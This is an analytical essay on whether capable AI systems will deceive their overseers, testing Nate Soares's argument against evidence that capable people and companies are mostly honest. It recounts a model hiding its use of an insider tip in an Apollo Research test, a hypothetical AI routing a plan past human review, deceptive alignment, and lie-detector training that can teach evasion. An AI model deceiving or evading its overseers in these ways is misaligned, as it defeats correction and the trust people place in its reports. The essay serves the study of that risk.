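# Why capable people are mostly honest, and what that shows about arguments that capable AI will deceive

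## Why a capable planner is expected to deceive

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. A long-standing worry is that capable systems will deceive the people in charge of them. One argument is that a capable system is good at finding ways to reach its goals, and at some point it will find that misleading those people is one of the ways. But people are good at this too, and many very able people hold positions of trust for decades without cheating anyone. This raises the question of why the argument would hold for machines when it seems to fail for people.

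An accountant who pays a company's suppliers and also checks the payments against the bank statements knows which invoices nobody reads. She could invent a supplier, pay it a few thousand a month, and arrange the books so that the auditor notices nothing. The money would be useful to her, but she does not take it. If an AI system that planned much better than she does had her job, with the same access and the same auditor, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes would expect it to behave worse. In his 2026 dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a fictional optimist asks him whether he really expects artificial superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so. He answers that he does, unless somebody invents techniques that do not yet exist.

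In a simulation, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave a language model a stock portfolio to manage, an email from a manager who needed better results, and an insider tip that promised a very profitable trade. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that the model sometimes hid its use of the tip when it reported to the manager, and that its written reasoning contained the plan to do so. The test shows that such behaviour can occur under pressure, but not whether greater capability makes it more likely. The argument that it does depends on a few definitions.

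An overseer is whoever assigns, checks and can correct an agent's work. The accountant's overseers are her employer and, more distantly, a regulator; an AI system's overseer is its developer or operator. Deception is knowingly causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves one's own aim. An accountant who accidentally transposes two digits has therefore not deceived anyone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which draws on a definition with roots in philosophy, counts true statements and strategic omissions as possible means of deception, so an accountant can deceive with a report in which every figure is correct but one account is missing.

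The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to a machine. In *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an automated judge labels a false report deceptive only if the agent had received the true information and ordinary error and tool failure cannot explain the report. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception only by its effects, regardless of intention, as signals that leave the receiver with false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is closer to everyday usage and defines strategic deception as the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something.

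A consequentialist planner chooses actions by their expected effect on outcomes it wants. It need not hold the ethical theory called consequentialism, or have any ethics at all. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in an online reference work on alignment, gives the example of people going to the airport in order to be in Oxford later. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a planner of this kind, but only within chess. A general planner can follow chains of cause and effect from one domain into another. For example, it could choose a chess move to win a tournament, use the prize money to rent a car, and use the car to fetch milk. The article includes "deceive the programmers" among the strategies to expect by default from such reasoning, once the planner has some grasp of the subject matter. For the accountant, that subject matter would be bookkeeping and her auditor's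 habits.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument in March 2023 in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He was responding to a proposal he kept hearing from researchers at large AI companies, that developers could simply train AI systems not to be deceptive and that this stood a decent chance of working. He does not number his premises, but the reasoning comes down to something like this:

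1. On at least some occasions, deceiving its overseers would serve the system's aims better than honesty would. This is a fact about the world, and it holds whether or not anything inside the system looks deceptive.
2. General problem-solving consists in finding facts that help with a goal and making use of them. As a system gets better at this in general, it gets better at finding and using this fact in particular.
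3. Training against visible deception changes what the system does, and perhaps what it thinks, in the situations that the training covers. It does not make the fact false.

The conclusion is that growing ability will tend to bring a system to deception by one route or another, "barring some great alignment feat".

The premise about the world contains two claims. The first is close to a truism: if false books would pay for the accountant's house, they would do so whatever her character. The second, that real AI systems will have aims which deception serves, is much stronger, and Soares mostly assumes it when a sceptic would want him to show it. He also slightly overstates his case when he calls the advantage of deception a fact about the world "rather than the AI", because whether deception is useful depends on the system's aims as well as on the world. Embezzling money would help the accountant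 if she wanted to buy a house, but not if she wanted to keep the company solvent.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about problem-solving, which Soares illustrates with a story. An AI system designs experiments that people run in a biology laboratory, and its training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down deceptive thoughts. The system detects human review of its instructions only as an unexplained delay, which it treats as one more obstacle, using habits of thought that worked well on harmless problems. It arrives at a plan that gets past the review, although no single step of its reasoning was deceptive. Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific. He concludes from it that any set of mental tools powerful enough for hard problems can combine in ways its builders did not foresee, so that trained aversions fail to cover plans the system represents abstractly.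 Developers could remove the tools, but the system is useful because of them.

The story is a slightly awkward example of deception. The imagined system never considers what the reviewers believe, so it is hard to say that it knowingly causes a false belief. Its behavior better fits the definition in *AI Deception*, which considers only effects. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center made a related complaint about a draft, which seemed to him to describe a system failing to understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that the problem is not a lack of understanding, since a system may understand its own workings and simply not care to report them. That reply is reasonable, but it describes a system that chooses to mislead, while the system in the story misleads without meaning to. The comparison with the accountant is about choice, since she knows what false books would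 do.

Xu also objected that, in his experience, people who hope to train honest systems mostly want to train them to report their internal states faithfully, which is more than penalising deceptive outputs. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major companies whose plan was to penalise deception.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested such training by adding a lie detector at the stage where responses are labelled. They found that the resulting model can become more honest or merely learn to fool the detector. Their summary of the study, *Avoiding AI Deception*, reports that deception fell under the right conditions, which included a detector that caught a high proportion of the lies. This is evidence against the view that penalties can only teach concealment. It is compatible with Soares's premise that people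 still prefer some false answers to true ones after such training, so a lie of that kind would still earn a better rating if it went undetected.

### Two ways out

Soares describes two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build a system whose goals deception would never serve. Such a system could use all its ability to consider whether to deceive its operators and remain harmless, because the correct answer would be no. Or developers could build a system whose goals deception would serve, but which never puts its thoughts together in a way that lets it notice and exploit this. He thinks most people who expect honest AI to be easy have the second kind of system in mind, and that they greatly underestimate how well developers would need to understand its thinking to build it.

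Soares gives his reasons in a companion piece published the same month. A system might not deceive because it fails to notice that deception is useful, or because it notices but doesn't use that knowledge. To address the first possibility, he imagines developers who want to keep a system from learning that the Earth is round. While the system is weak, they can do this by feeding it flat-earth rants. A more capable system can compare the shadows in Alexandria and Syene and use trigonometry to work out the Earth's shape and circumference. The developers can't train away trigonometry without ruining the system. Truths are connected, so evidence for any one of them turns up in many places. Soares thinks advantages are much the same, so if developers block one way to get a benefit, a capable planner will find another.

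He admits that he offers this analogy with little defence. It needs more, because an agent that disbelieves a well-supported truth has made a mistake, while an agent that passes up an advantage may just want something else more. The accountant can know exactly how to steal the money and still leave it alone without reasoning badly.

Soares could answer that someone who cares that much about honesty would not, all things considered, gain by deceiving, which makes her an example of his first solution. This is consistent, but it makes whether deception is beneficial, his "fact about the world", depend on everything the agent cares about. Whether an AI system will come to care about honesty depends on its training, and reflection on the nature of problem-solving cannot settle it. The form of the restraint probably matters too. A planner uses its ability to pursue whatever it wants, including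 honesty if it wants that, but it would treat a bare block on certain thoughts as an obstacle to work around.

A more compact version of the argument gives restraint a place of its own. It comes from a comment of February 2024 under *Difficulty classes for alignment properties*, a forum post that treats deception as a property of an agent and its environment taken together. According to the commenter, deception arises in an AI system if

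- the system has some goal,
- its environment makes deceiving people a good strategy for reaching that goal, and
- no limit within the system prevents it from finding and carrying out the strategy.

An internal limit might be an architecture too simple to express the strategy, a tendency of the training process to settle on other strategies, or a constraint that the system acquired from training on human ratings. The commenter writes "if" rather than "only if" because deception can have other origins. The commenter also has much less doubt that the real world rewards deception than that a system will have the relevant goal or lack the relevant limit. The post's author replied that the argument clearly holds for systems of unbounded power, but that in practice it depends on how powerful the system is, how strongly its situation rewards deception, and how many indirect means it has. That seems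 right, and it applies to offices as well, where an accountant who reconciles her own payments has more opportunity to deceive than a clerk who needs a second signature on every payment.

### Neighbouring arguments

Two other arguments for AI deception often appear alongside this one. The counting argument is that more of the possible goals compatible with a system's training lead to deception than to honesty, so training will probably produce a goal that leads to deception. Simplicity arguments are that training favours simple solutions, and that an arbitrary simple goal, plus the inference that looking good is useful, may be simpler than a faithful copy of what the developers wanted. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers which models training is likely to select. These arguments concern which goals a system ends up with, whereas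 Soares takes the goals as given and asks what an able planner will do about them. They also support a narrower conclusion, that a system will be deceptively aligned. *Deceptive Alignment* introduced this term in 2019 for a system that behaves well in training to protect a different objective from modification. Unlike ordinary deception, this requires a long-term plan, like that of an accountant who is scrupulous throughout her probation so that the company will later leave her alone with the books.

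In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, Byrnes illustrates the difference with a system that developers train to make money by rewarding it whenever a bank balance rises. If the training works well enough, the system may start sending strangers fraudulent emails full of deliberate lies, even if it doesn't know that it is an AI or that anyone is training it. Byrnes takes no side on how likely deceptive alignment is, and reports estimates ranging from below 1 per cent to Hubinger's view that it is likely, with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith at roughly 25 per cent. He thinks the case for ordinary deception is far stronger. Honesty is often the best policy, but he expects a capable system to exploit the exceptions, as it would exploit anything else in its surroundings, unless its developers take specific steps to prevent this. Someone who thinks deceptive alignment is very unlikely can therefore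 still accept all of Soares's argument.

That argument applies to people as well as machines. On at least one occasion, falsifying the books would serve the accountant's aims. She is good at her job because she notices such opportunities, which is also how she would catch a colleague stealing. Her upbringing, her professional examinations and the dismissal of that colleague may all have taught her not to steal, but the unread invoices still give her the opportunity. Even the internal limits in the compact version, which the commenter describes in terms of architectures and ratings, have human counterparts in temperament and conscience. Arbital treats planning across domains as a critical part of human intelligence, which makes people the clearest existing example of the kind of agent the argument describes. Anyone who accepts the premises should therefore either expect the accountant to steal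 or be able to explain what stops her.

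## The objection from honest people, employees and companies

The accountant's honesty is a problem for Soares's argument, because the argument seems to imply that she will steal. Philosophers call this a proves-too-much objection. The objector applies an argument's reasoning to a case where everyone already knows the answer, and gets the wrong answer.

Suppose a surveyor predicts that a new bridge will collapse because heavy lorries will cross it, but the old bridge beside it has carried the same lorries for sixty years. Either his premise that such lorries bring down bridges is false, or he has left a premise out. The missing premise might be, for example, that the new bridge has thinner steel. If he adds it, his argument no longer applies to the old bridge, but he has to show that the steel is thinner. The old bridge's survival doesn't show which mistake he made or prove that the new bridge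 is safe.

Soares's argument needs a name that also covers other people's versions of it. The consequentialist deception argument is that a capable planner will tend to find and use the fact that deceiving its overseers would serve its aims better than honesty. The objection to it goes like this:

1. The consequentialist deception argument applies to any capable planner that would sometimes gain, by its own aims, from deceiving its overseers.
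2. Many people, and many of the companies they work for, are capable planners of this kind.
3. If the argument were sound as it stands, these people and companies would tend to deceive their overseers, and the abler ones would do it more.
4. For the most part, they don't.
5. So the argument has a false premise, or it lacks a premise that it needs.

A defender of Soares's argument could deny that people are mostly honest, which is a question about measured rates of cheating. A defender could also point to the word "tend" and say that the tendency exists in people but something else nearly always outweighs it. That may well be true, but then the prediction about AI depends on what outweighs the tendency in people and whether AI systems will have it too, and Soares's premises don't cover that.

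### Clever people who trick others

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, gave a version of the objection about individuals in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast on risks from AI. They were discussing power in general, and whether more competent agents tend to end up with more of the world's resources, through trade or theft. Grace thought they do, other things being equal, but said that people who make predictions often find a true model and then forget how much else is going on. She said the cleverest people are not far ahead of everyone else. Filan disagreed, because the most competent people seemed to him to achieve amazing success much more often. Grace replied that they also need luck and good connections, and that others have to trust them to some extent before letting them into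 powerful positions.

Filan suggested that a clever agent could trick people into this. Grace answered that clever people who try to trick others often do quite badly, or do well only for a while, because other people are on their guard and try to stop anyone they distrust. She conceded that people trick each other pretty often but doubted that it works in the long run.

Deception that is very likely to succeed once can still be a bad long-term strategy. Suppose an accountant has a 99 per cent chance of getting any one false invoice past the auditor, and she submits one a month for ten years. If each month is independent of the others, the chance that the auditor never catches her is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent.

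Filan thought that people and dogs were a better comparison than clever and less clever people. He said he wasn't that good at tricking people, but he had tricked dogs. Grace accepted that at some level of ability tricking humans might become just as easy. She also pointed out that the animals people trick can barely communicate and have few concepts, while people who notice someone using a loophole often change the rules on the spot. She complained that "the model here should have a lot more parts in it", though she did not deny that an agent could win by intelligence alone.

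Grace said this nearly two years before Soares published *Deep Deceptiveness*, and she was discussing how agents gain power, which is a bigger project than misleading an employer. Still, her point bears on his premise that deception would sometimes serve a system's aims better than honesty. If tricksters mostly end up worse off, that premise holds less often than it seems to, and the accountant may be honest because fraud is a bad bet. But that gives us no reason to trust an AI that could expect to gain from fraud.

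### Training that works on people

Two readers debated in the comments under *Deep Deceptiveness* how hard it is to teach honesty. One defended Soares, arguing that "avoid deception" is a much less natural category than an engineering goal, and so is much harder to teach with rewards that depend on simple observations. The other said that training people to be honest "does work", and asked why the difference in difficulty should be too large for better training data to overcome.

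The comparison with people is somewhat persuasive here. Parents, schools and professional bodies teach honesty without a precise definition of deception, and they react only to the lies they notice, which are surely a small and unrepresentative sample. Yet the accountant can recognise a misleading entry in a bookkeeping system that did not exist when she was a child. Her teachers' lessons, like the penalties in Soares's premise about training, did not remove the advantage of deception. She could still use the unread invoices to deceive people, but she does not.

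The defender replied that people have the relevant biases built in, and that even so they do not reliably avoid deceiving each other. If the claim about biases is right, it supplies a missing premise, because upbringing then works only on a creature already disposed to learn from it.

The same exchange contains a second proves-too-much objection, about poetry. The defender had argued that there are so many possible categories that no ordinary amount of training data could pick out an unnatural one. The objector replied that this reasoning would rule out machine learning altogether, and that language models learned to write poetry even though it is also a small target without a good definition. The defender then said that models picked up poetry while learning a much more general task, predicting text, and that a slightly wrong idea of deception could do a great deal of harm, while one of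 poetry does none. This is a fair answer of the thinner-steel kind, but the part about harm is a new argument. It concerns how much precision honesty requires and doesn't depend on the number of possible categories.

### Companies

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies the same test to companies. She is responding to the broader argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence, which she sets out in three steps: such systems will probably pursue goals, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and the systems will be able to take control of the future.

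She then applies the same argument to corporations. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A company that cares only about revenue might be useful for a while, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals people would want it to have, and large companies can do things far beyond any individual's ability. A couple of parts do not carry over, but she doesn't think the argument depends on them. The conclusion would be that companies will probably destroy humanity or take control of the future away from it. Grace agrees that the argument points to real problems with companies, but says people do not generally consider those problems a threat to human existence.

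We can make the same substitution in the argument about deception. Companies are overseen by regulators, auditors and tax authorities. They would sometimes profit from misleading these overseers, and they employ clever people to find profitable opportunities. If the consequentialist deception argument were complete, we would expect the largest and best-advised companies to deceive their regulators routinely.

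But companies are not entirely separate evidence. A company can carry out a fraud only if some of its employees are willing to do the work and the others don't report it, so part of a company's honesty is the honesty of people like the accountant. Grace anticipates a reply close to this one, that companies consist of humans who can to some extent rein them in. Grace also anticipates two other replies, that companies are not smart enough to destroy the world and that they do not pursue their goals coherently enough.

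She asks anyone who relies on one of these to write it into the original argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to companies. She does not say that any of them is wrong. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein later tried to fill this gap for corporations. The request is demanding because whatever is added has to be defended. Someone who says that companies are not smart enough has replaced "a capable planner will tend to deceive" with "a planner more capable than any company will tend to deceive", and has to say how much more capable, and why the tendency should appear only at that level. Someone who says that the accountant has a conscience has replaced it with "a capable planner without a conscience will tend to deceive", and has to give a reason to think that an AI system will not have one.

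With enough additions of this sort, the argument stops applying to honest people, so the objection no longer works. A very able person with no scruples, no fear of the auditor and aims far from her employer's probably would steal. But every addition is also a claim about AI that could be false.

Despite this objection, Grace thought in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, although she did not see how someone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommends a podcast version of her own case that AI poses such a risk.

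### When deception is worth it

In the 2022 essay, Grace mentions that one of her goals is some good romance. She thinks taking over the universe would help if it took no effort or resources, but it would take an absurd amount of both, so she does not consider it. Whether a goal justifies a drastic step, including deception, therefore depends on how much the step would help and how much effort, resources and risk it would involve. A false invoice would help the accountant buy a house, but it might not be worth the risk.

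An inequality makes the quantities explicit. Deception is worth more to an agent than honesty when

pS + (1 − p)F − c > H

This is the deception condition. All the values in it are values to the agent, by its own aims:

- p is the chance that the agent escapes detection.
- S is the value of deceiving successfully.
- F is the value of the outcome if the overseers catch the agent.
- c is intrinsic restraint, the cost that the agent attaches to deceiving as such, even when nobody will find out.
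- H is the value of working honestly.

Neither Soares nor Grace uses this inequality. It is a reconstruction to aid explanation, and it is closely related to a model of crime that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalls how he began to think about crime. He was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the fine against the cost of the car park, then parked on the street and did not get a ticket.

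In Becker's 1968 model, a person commits an offence if it has a higher expected utility than spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected utility of an offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, including any psychological income, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U converts money into utility. Becker's p is the chance of conviction, so it goes up when the p in the deception condition goes down.

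Becker thought that criminals differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not in their basic motivation. This is close to the picture behind the consequentialist deception argument, in which the honest accountant and the thief are the same sort of planner in different circumstances. But he did not think that only fear of punishment keeps people honest. His 1968 model has a catch-all variable for other influences, including a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. His Nobel lecture is more explicit, saying that moral considerations keep many people from committing crimes even when crime would be profitable and there is no danger of detection. He adds that if everyone were always like this, there would be no need for police or jails. The deception condition has a separate term, c, for this restraint because much of the disagreement about AI is about whether AI systems will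 have it.

### A worked example

Suppose that honest work is worth 100 to the accountant and a successful fraud is worth 150. Being caught by the auditor is worth −400, because she would lose her job and her profession. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how the terms interact. The table gives the value of deception for different levels of restraint and chances of escaping detection. She deceives only where that value is above 100.

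| Intrinsic restraint | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 95 | 144.5 | 150 |
| c = 30 | 65 | 114.5 | 120 |
| c = 60 | 35 | 84.5 | 90 |

Suppose an accountant has a restraint of 30 and a 90% chance of getting away with deception. Deception is worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 400 − 30 = 65 to her, which is less than honesty is worth, so she stays honest. Over the years she learns where the auditor looks, and her chance of success rises to 99%. Deception is now worth 114.5, which is more than honesty, so she steals. Soares worries about this kind of case, where someone with the same aims and conscience stops being honest after many years because she has become more skilled.

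An accountant with a restraint of 60 can learn all the same things and stay honest, because at p = 0.99 deception is worth only 84.5 to her. Further practice would not change this, since deception would be worth only 90 even if she were certain to succeed.

As long as success is better for the agent than getting caught (F < S), pS + (1 − p)F can never be greater than S, so deception is never worth more than S − c. If c is at least S − H, then S − c is at most H, and deception is never worth more than honesty, whatever p is. The quantity S − H is the goal divergence, which is how much more the agent would gain, by its own aims, from successful deception than from honest work. In the example it is 50. An agent whose restraint is at least as large as its goal divergence stays honest however good it becomes at avoiding detection.

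So the step from skill to deception, which Soares's argument needs, can fail even in an agent that plans perfectly well. But a small amount of restraint may not be enough to keep an agent honest. The accountant with a restraint of 30 has a conscience, but stayed honest only while the auditor was reasonably good.

Overseers can also try to make up for weaker detection with heavier punishment. Becker points out that a state can spend less on catching criminals and keep the expected punishment the same by punishing those it convicts more severely. In the example this quickly becomes impractical, because there is a limit to what an employer can take away. The accountant with a restraint of 30 would stay honest at p = 0.99 only if her employer lowered F from −400 to −1,850. At p = 0.999, F would have to be −19,850.

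The condition covers a single occasion, but a planner that works for years meets many, and one of them may be unusually tempting. It also covers only when deception is worth more to an agent, not whether the agent notices. Some people are probably honest because they never notice that deception would benefit them, as in one of Soares's two ways out. Grace argues more generally that an agent can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. No physical system can consistently maximise anything, because the computation is intractable, and she counts people among the systems that only approximate maximisation.

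### Where the replies come in

Defenders of the consequentialist deception argument have several ways to explain why the accountant is honest and an AI system would not be, and these concern different quantities in the inequality. One is that AI systems will have aims further from those of their overseers than employees do. This would make S − H larger, so a restraint that is sufficient in a person may be too small. Another is that people are honest because they lack the power to deceive and win. This concerns p and F, since a system that could hide its actions would have a higher p, and one that its overseers could not punish or correct would lose less if discovered. A third is that people have social drives that AI systems may lack, in which case c might be close to zero in a machine.

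The effect of greater ability is harder to predict. It most obviously changes p, as in the example, but it could also raise S, because a more capable accountant might see how to take over the company when a less capable one would only pad its invoices. It could also lower c. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares compares trained aversions that fail to cover abstract plans to people who would not stab a hundred civilians in a line-up but might be willing to drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands. If c depends on how an agent describes its plan to itself, an agent that can find more descriptions may also find one that bothers it less. The accountant whose c is 60 is safe at any p only while S is at most 160. If S stays at 150, c must stay at or above 50.

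Ability can also favour honesty. Becker notes that people have less incentive to turn to crime when they can earn more legally. Able people can usually earn a good living honestly, which raises the payoff from honesty, and they have a reputation to lose, which lowers the expected payoff from fraud. So the more capable accountant may have a better chance of getting away with fraud but less reason to try it.

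At p = 0.9, an accountant with no conscience stays honest, because deception is worth 95 to her and honesty is worth 100. Her employer can't tell her apart from the accountant with a restraint of 60 without seeing what each of them does when she is sure nobody will check. Grace thinks this kind of self-interest does much to restrain people in human society. She writes that most of the time even particularly evil people do nothing too objectionable, because it would not be in their interests. She expects such incentives to keep a smaller range of aims in check in more capable agents.

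## How honest capable people and institutions are

The objection depends on the factual claim that capable people and companies mostly don't deceive their overseers. This is hard to check, because dishonest people can lie when asked how honest they are, and a count of people who get caught leaves out successful deceivers. Experimenters have partly solved this problem by setting up situations in which they already know what honest answers would look like.

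### When lying is safe and pays

In a common design, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets more money for a higher one. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenters can estimate how much a large group lied, because honest people should report each number about a sixth of the time and average 3.5. The p in the deception condition is practically 1 here, so a participant with no intrinsic restraint would report a six whatever they rolled.

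*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies in which people could gain by misreporting private information, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, although economists had assumed for decades that people lie about such information whenever it pays. Some lied as much as they could, some lied a little, and many seem not to have lied at all. Higher stakes made little difference, but even the high stakes were only tens of dollars.

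Abeler and colleagues also tested competing explanations and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Only the first is intrinsic restraint. Someone who rolls a two and claims a five because a six would look suspicious is partly protecting her reputation, and might claim the six if nobody would ever see her report. So c probably accounts for less than the full three-quarters.

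Experiments like these do not give a single rate of human honesty. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, using dice, coin flips, number puzzles that participants marked themselves, and games in which one player advises another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, people behaved differently depending on the task, which affected how common dishonesty appeared to be. *The truth about lies* also found signs that journals had published some results more readily than others. More seriously, in 2021 a leading journal retracted a well-known 2012 paper on honesty by Shu and colleagues because of fabricated data.

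*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest field experiment on honesty. Research assistants handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant would walk up to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, tell an employee that he had found the wallet round the corner, ask the employee to take care of it, and leave. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

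Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Across those three countries, employees reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one.

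Fear of punishment does not seem to explain this. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in American state laws on lost property had no meaningful effect on the pattern. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of their money, so people were not keeping the cash and returning the rest. Part of the explanation is concern for the owner. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner. The other part is what Cohn and colleagues call theft aversion, a reluctance to see oneself as a thief. In surveys in the same three countries, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

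This affects the deception condition because the accountant example treated c as fixed. If theft aversion grows with the amount at stake, c rises with S, and a bigger temptation can make a person more honest. The wallet results are evidence that this happens up to about $94, but we can't infer from them whether it still happens with sums large enough to buy a house.

Most people did not predict the result. A sample of 299 members of the public expected Americans to report 73 per cent of the empty wallets, 65 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 55 per cent of those with the larger one. A group of 279 leading academic economists did better but still expected a slight fall, from 69 to 66 per cent. Answers to follow-up questions suggest that the public exaggerated the role of narrow self-interest. That is also the easiest mistake to make when reasoning about the accountant from her opportunities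 alone.

The wallets are imperfect evidence about deception. An employee who keeps one has taken something but need not have lied to anyone, and her employer probably never asks about it. The measure also undercounts honesty, because someone who put the wallet in a drawer in case the owner came back counts as not having reported it. Reporting rates ranged from 14 to 76 per cent across countries, and a country's wealth explains only a little of that variation. An objector who says "people are mostly honest" is generalising over countries where people behave very differently by this measure.

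### Employees whose overseer looks away

The employees at the counters were dealing with a stranger's property. Deceiving an employer is closer to what the consequentialist deception argument is about, and the best-known experiment on it took place at an American telemarketing company. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the study's 768 employees, who phoned people to ask for donations to a non-profit. Their pay rose with the number of people who agreed to give, so they could earn more by reporting made-up agreements. To discourage this, the company phoned back some of the supposed donors.

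*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested economists' rational cheater model, in which employees cheat whenever the benefit to them exceeds the expected cost. In the experiment, a company varied over time how many of its employees' false reports it appeared to catch. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when getting caught seemed less likely, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Employees who thought the company treated them well were less inclined to take advantage of it.

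This is an example of the deception condition in a real office. The company changed p for everyone, but only some employees responded by cheating, presumably because the others had a larger c. That isn't certain, since some of the others may not have noticed that checking had become laxer. Still, the result is awkward for both sides, because the consequentialist deception argument describes the employees who cheated quite well and the others badly, though they all did the same job.

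The way people are paid also affects how honest they are. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment at another call centre, compared a fixed wage with pay that depended on how workers performed relative to one another. It covered more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers. Relative pay made workers more productive, but it also led to considerable cheating and to sabotage of colleagues. It hadn't changed the workers' characters, but it gave them more to gain from a false report and made them rivals.

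Public servants are a useful comparison because their supervisors often see little of what they do and can't easily sack them. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates studied American federal employees, social workers and police officers, using surveys and records from observers who accompanied police on patrol. They found that most of them worked hard most of the time. The best explanation was that they cared about the work itself and about the opinion of their fellow workers. Supervisors had rather little influence.

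If Brehm and Gates are right, fear of supervisors explains only a small part of good conduct in these jobs. But shirking is different from deception, and people surveyed about their own diligence have an obvious reason to exaggerate it. The police evidence is better in that respect because it comes from observers, although officers may well shirk less when an observer is in the car.

### Whether abler people deceive more

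The consequentialist deception argument also implies that abler people should deceive more. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2016) tested this with 427 Israeli soldiers in their first year of service. Each soldier rolled a die out of sight and reported the number to a coordinator, and each point reported earned half an hour's early release from the base on Thursday afternoon. The typical soldier said three extra hours off were worth 100 shekels to him, when non-combat soldiers earned 300 to 500 shekels a month. Any soldier who lied was also deceiving an overseer, because the unit's commander acted on the reports.

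The average report was 3.87. Complete honesty would give an average of 3.5 and complete dishonesty 6, so the soldiers took about 15 per cent of the possible gain from lying. Ruffle and Tobol compared the reports with each soldier's military entrance score, which runs from 41 to 56. Soldiers who scored below 52, the threshold for officer training, averaged 4.21. Those who scored 52 or above averaged 3.5, the result expected from an honest group.

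The entrance score is a poor measure of ability alone. For men, a third of it comes from an interview in which the interviewers try to spot unreliable candidates, and the written exams ask the same question in several ways to see whether the answers agree. The score may therefore reflect the army's skill at identifying honest people. To separate ability from this screening, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with 156 civilians at a Jerusalem shopping mall, paying 10 shekels a point. They tested the civilians' reasoning with a set of pattern puzzles and the cognitive reflection test, which has three questions whose obvious answers are wrong.

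| Test result | Share who claimed a six |
|---|---|
| No reflection questions right | 41.5% |
| One right | 18.4% |
| Two right | 17.5% |
| All three right | 7.7% |
| 5 to 9 of the 12 pattern puzzles right | 47.5% |
| 10 right | 21.4% |
| 11 or 12 right | about 11% |

An honest group would claim a six about 16.7 per cent of the time. The people with the weakest results claimed far too many, which is strong evidence that they lied. But the people with the best results claimed suspiciously few. This may be chance, since the groups were small, or some of the ablest people may have reported a lower number than they rolled to avoid looking like liars. The soldiers also claimed too few sixes, and Ruffle and Tobol suggest that a soldier may not have wanted his friends to watch him leave three hours early. So some of what looks like greater honesty among abler people could be greater care about appearances,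 which would be much less reassuring in an agent that had learned to tell when nobody was looking.

Other studies disagree about whether more intelligent people cheat less. Ruffle and Tobol cite work from 1928 in which Hartshorne and May tested more than 10,000 children for cheating, lying and stealing, and estimated the correlation between intelligence and deception at −0.5 to −0.6. Later studies found that students with low grades cheat most in exams. Much of this may have little to do with conscience, because a pupil who knows the answers has no need to copy them, so for her H is already close to S. But Fosgaard and colleagues reported in 2013 that people with higher scores on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to cheat.

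A 2014 meta-analysis of 35 samples of workers by Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh found a correlation of −0.02 between general mental ability and counterproductive work behaviour, which includes theft, sabotage and unexcused absence. A correlation that small is useless for predicting anything about an individual. A 2013 meta-analysis of 48 samples by O'Boyle and colleagues found that intelligence also had average correlations close to zero with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, traits that make people readier to exploit others. The results did not support the idea of the evil genius or the opposite idea that people become manipulative to compensate for low intelligence.

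Ability could affect the reasons for deceiving even if abler people deceive about as often as others. An abler employee has a better chance of escaping detection but also a better career to lose, and these effects could roughly cancel out. If so, an agent with the skill but no career to lose could have more reason to deceive.

### What fraud records leave out

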